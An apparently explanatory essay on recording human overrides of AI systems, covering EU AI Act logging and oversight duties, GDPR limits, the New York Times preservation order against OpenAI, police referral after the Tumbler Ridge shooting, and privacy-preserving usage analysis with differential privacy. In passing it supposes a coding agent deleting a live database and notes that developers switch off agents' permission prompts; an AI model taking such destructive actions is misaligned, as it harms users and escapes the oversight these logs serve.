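The EDPS writes that people who oversee automated decisions may not override an output because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to be right. A log can make this fear more reasonable, because an employee who overrides the system leaves a dated entry that a manager can question, but has nothing to explain after following it.

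Pressure from above can have the same effect without an explicit threat. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but according to the EDPS many processed them without doing so properly, partly because the agency's targets rewarded a high number of notices.

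The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If these findings are right, a record of overrides partly measures what employees think their employer wants.

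None of this isolates the effect of logging. A company could test that effect by telling a random half of its staff that managers see individual override counts, and the other half that engineers see only totals. It would then plant the same wrong outputs in both groups' work. If the first group overrode fewer of them, the monitoring would be discouraging the overrides it was meant to record.

Honest reasons for overrides are probably even easier to lose than honest overrides. Researchers found broken hospital alerts through furious comments from clinicians, who presumably didn't expect a manager to hold the words against them. A clinician who does expect that will choose a safe menu option, such as a promise to monitor the patient.

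The EDPS warns against scapegoating human overseers for a system's failures. A developer who fears blame for approving a command without reading it might turn off the permission prompts, leaving fewer human decisions in the log.

One remedy is to keep individual counts out of performance reviews and show analysts codes instead of names. Investigating misuse sometimes requires a name, so a small security team could hold the key linking codes to names and use it only with a second person's approval. This would reassure staff only if they believed managers couldn't get the key.

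### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for logs and human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, lending and law enforcement, and some built into regulated products. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Main duty | What it requires for overrides |
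|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | It doesn't mention them |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | They must be possible, but there is no duty to log them |
| 19 | Providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months | They must keep an override if the log contains it |
| 26 | Deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months | They must keep an override if the log contains it |

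The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. The article does not require the system to record these actions.

Any duty to log overrides must therefore come from Article 12. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs of events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, tracking its performance after sale, and helping deployers monitor it. There is a good argument that overrides qualify. Suppose a bank's staff keep reversing credit scores because the system confuses customers with the same name. Those reversals may be the first sign that the system is dangerous to the people it scores, so leaving them out of the log would make that risk harder to identify.

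The main argument on the other side is that the legislators asked explicitly for records of human involvement when they wanted them. Article 12 lists the minimum contents of logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and the list includes the identities of the people who verify a match. It gives no such list for other high-risk systems. Even the biometric list omits the verifiers' decisions, so a log could meet it by naming two people who checked a match without showing that they rejected it.

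The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, and that the choice should follow from the system's purpose and risk assessment. So the Act covers overrides only by implication, if at all. A provider whose risk assessment relies on people catching mistakes would find it hard to justify a log that doesn't record when they do.

Technical standards may determine in practice which events must be logged. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, describes a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, that lists user or operator interventions as one of three triggers for logging. A European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), refers to that standard and has its own requirements for choosing events to log. Another part of the same series, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026),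 has requirements for functions that let people disregard, override and reverse outputs. These are drafts, so a company can't yet rely on them to prove compliance.

Recording only that someone clicked "override" might not satisfy the legal duty to keep records. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't meet Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was in charge. It proposes also recording transfers of authority, moments of oversight, attempts to correct mistakes and who made the final decision. Such a log could distinguish employees who considered an output from those who merely passed it on. However, the paper tests the idea only on an invented hiring process and one public court case. The log would also be a much more detailed record of how each employee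 works.

National Law Review reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start that August. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law, such as some medical devices.

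These rules won't cover many of the records in the earlier cases. A coding agent that maintains a company's website is not normally a high-risk system, and the Act's deployer duties don't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. For most coding agents and chat services, the company will still largely decide what to log.

### How data-protection law limits the log

EU data-protection rules still apply to personal data processed under the AI Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The most important of these rules is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to collect personal data for a specified purpose, collect only what that purpose requires, and keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

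The purpose rule matters most to employees. If a bank tells its staff that it records overrides to find faults in a credit model, it can't simply start using the same log to decide who gets a bonus. Staff consent wouldn't solve the problem, because employees can rarely refuse an employer freely.

Minimisation is harder to reconcile with proof of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, advises companies to be able to show a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A company could do this without putting the name on every log entry, by using a code in the log and keeping a restricted list of who was on duty. The draft ISO standard similarly includes user IDs only where privacy permits.

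Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep logs for at least six months unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 has the same exception for deployers. Six months is enough to compare overrides before and after most software updates, but not to investigate a rejected loan applicant's complaint that arrives in the eighth month.

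The GDPR also lets EU countries set specific rules for employees' data, and German works councils, which represent staff, have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behavior. The AI Act leaves stronger national protections for workers in place. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that before using a high-risk system at work, employers must inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be "subject to" the system. A loan officer who supervises a credit model may not be "subject to" it, and could then learn about the model without learning that the employer counts each disagreement with it.

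These rules may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A company may also be unable to keep a promise to delete data because of a lawsuit about something else. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered even conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

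OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) calls the demand to keep records an overreach that conflicts with the company's privacy commitments. The order covered most consumer accounts and business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect business customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing their data. Such contracts can also leave a misalignment alert with no reason given.

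The court had a statistical reason to preserve deleted conversations, because people who delete conversations may use the service differently from those who don't. The same problem affects anyone who studies overrides. If 1% of conversations involved misuse, and users deleted 40% of those and 5% of the rest, misuse would make up only 0.63% of the remaining conversations. An analyst who relied on the surviving log would then underestimate the rate of misuse by more than a third.

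The parties later agreed to end the general duty from 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to continue saving output from accounts associated with websites that the news organisations had identified.

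Keeping all this data didn't help anyone detect misuse. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access it, and only to meet legal obligations. The longer storage reduced users' privacy without improving safety, although using their deleted chats for other purposes would have intruded on their privacy more.

A separate dispute concerned which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a judge upheld orders to produce a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, from the tens of billions that OpenAI holds. OpenAI had proposed to search for and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The court rejected that proposal and OpenAI's privacy objection.

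In de-identifying the sample, OpenAI allegedly redacted it so heavily that the court called it unusable, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and hiding tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The copyright case was still awaiting a ruling in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

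In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, answered OpenAI's privacy argument by saying that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data to begin with. He is right about data that serves no purpose, but a service that stored nothing couldn't recognise a user who returns to a refused request two weeks later.

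One compromise is to delete the text early and keep a short record of the event for longer. For example, a service could delete conversations after 30 days but keep the date, the category of the refusal and a code for the account for a year. An analyst could still see that an account had met five refusals about weapons since March. But once the text was deleted, nobody could check whether the classifier had put them in the right category, so an innocent user, such as a novelist, would have more trouble clearing their name.

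### Whether to tell the police

The second dispute is about a company that didn't pass a warning on to the police. In February 2026 an attacker carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal and other outlets then reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. The company had considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. OpenAI later changed its criteria and said it would now refer such an account to the police.

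The strongest reason to tell the police is that they may have information the company lacks, such as earlier visits to the person's home or a record of owning guns. A violent conversation that means little by itself could be alarming alongside these. A ban also only stops the person from using that account, and afterward the company can no longer see what they are planning.

This makes imminence a poor test. The attack happened about eight months after the ban, so a plan might well not have looked imminent in June. After the company closed the account, it had little chance of seeing the danger become more immediate. A test of how specific and credible the threat is would avoid this problem.

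The first argument against routine reporting is that attacks are rare, even among people banned for violent content. Suppose a service bans 20,000 accounts a year for such content, and four of their owners go on to attack someone. If the service reported every account, only one report in 5,000 would concern a future attacker. The others would include novelists, angry teenagers and people with distressing thoughts who wanted help. A visit from armed police can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who expect one may stop confiding in anyone. Some governments would also use such reports against dissidents.

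A narrower rule could require a named target, a date or signs that the person has a weapon. If 200 accounts met it, including those of two of the four attackers, one report in 100 would concern a future attacker. That could be worth a discreet check by the police, but the rule would still miss the other two attackers.

Nobody outside OpenAI can supply the real numbers. The public learned of this account because an attack followed, and similar accounts whose owners harmed nobody don't make the news. Nobody knows whether reporting the account to the police would have prevented the shooting. If companies published how many accounts they considered reporting, how many they reported and how often the police found a real threat, governments could set the threshold for reporting with less guesswork.

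The law sometimes requires companies to report suspected crimes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that store users' content to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The company must still judge what amounts to a suspicion.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

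For faults that affect many people, analysts may not need to read individual conversations. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few users, and a model checks the rest for private information. Analysts see entries such as "help with debugging web applications" and the size of each group.

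The method can reveal misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Each request was an ordinary writing task, but together they formed an unusual group. A team could apply the same method to denials or complaints, for example to find that hundreds of users had stopped an agent from editing the same kind of file.

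Clio relies on models to remove private details, and a model can miss some. In 2025, Google researchers proposed Urania, a system that offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. It groups conversations and selects keywords for each group with methods that satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. Anthropic's Economic Index uses Clio to report which kinds of work people do with Claude.

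### What differential privacy hides

The simplest form of differential privacy adds random noise to a count. Suppose a company wants to publish how many people switched off a coding agent's permission prompts last month, and each person can add at most one to the count. A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. A number called epsilon sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy. The standard deviation of the noise is:

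√2 × (largest change one person can make ÷ epsilon)

With epsilon at 0.5, the noise added to the count has a standard deviation of √2 × (1 ÷ 0.5), or about 2.8. Any published result is at most about 1.65 times as likely if a given person switched off the prompts as if they didn't, so a manager can learn very little about that person from the count.

| | True number of bypasses | Standard deviation of the noise | Range of 95% of published counts |
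|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 3 | 2.8 | About −3 to 9 |
| The whole fleet | 3,000 | 2.8 | About 2,994 to 3,006 |

The team's count is almost useless, because a team with no bypasses would appear to have three or more about 11% of the time. The count for the fleet (all of the company's installations) is accurate to within a fraction of a percent. Even if the company received only noisy counts from 1,000 teams with three bypasses each, the standard deviation of their sum would be about 89, or 3% of the true total of 3,000.

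Publishing the team's count every week would make the true number easier to estimate, because the noise averages out. If the team had three bypasses every week for a year, the average of the 52 published counts would have a standard deviation of only about 0.4. The same averaging would weaken the privacy protection, because a manager could learn much more about the people in the team. A company therefore has to limit how many counts it publishes, as well as the detail in each one.

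The limit of one event per person also hides repeated bypasses. A developer who switches off the prompts 60 times in a month counts the same as one who does it once, although an investigator would be more interested in the first. If the company let each person contribute up to 20 events, the standard deviation of the noise would rise to about 57. The fleet's total would still be readable, but the noise would hide one developer's repeated bypasses.

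This kind of privacy protection therefore makes common faults easier to discover than rare ones. The noisy counts will show if a model update makes an agent edit the wrong files for thousands of users, but not if it makes the agent delete a live database for three users, however many other users the company has. Clio's minimum group size has a similar effect, since a single person planning an attack doesn't form a group.

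Rare and serious cases need a separate process in which a few authorised people can read the original record. The company should log each time they do so. The AI Act will sometimes make this access necessary, because Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and the authorities immediately, and a noisy count lacks the detail needed to investigate one.
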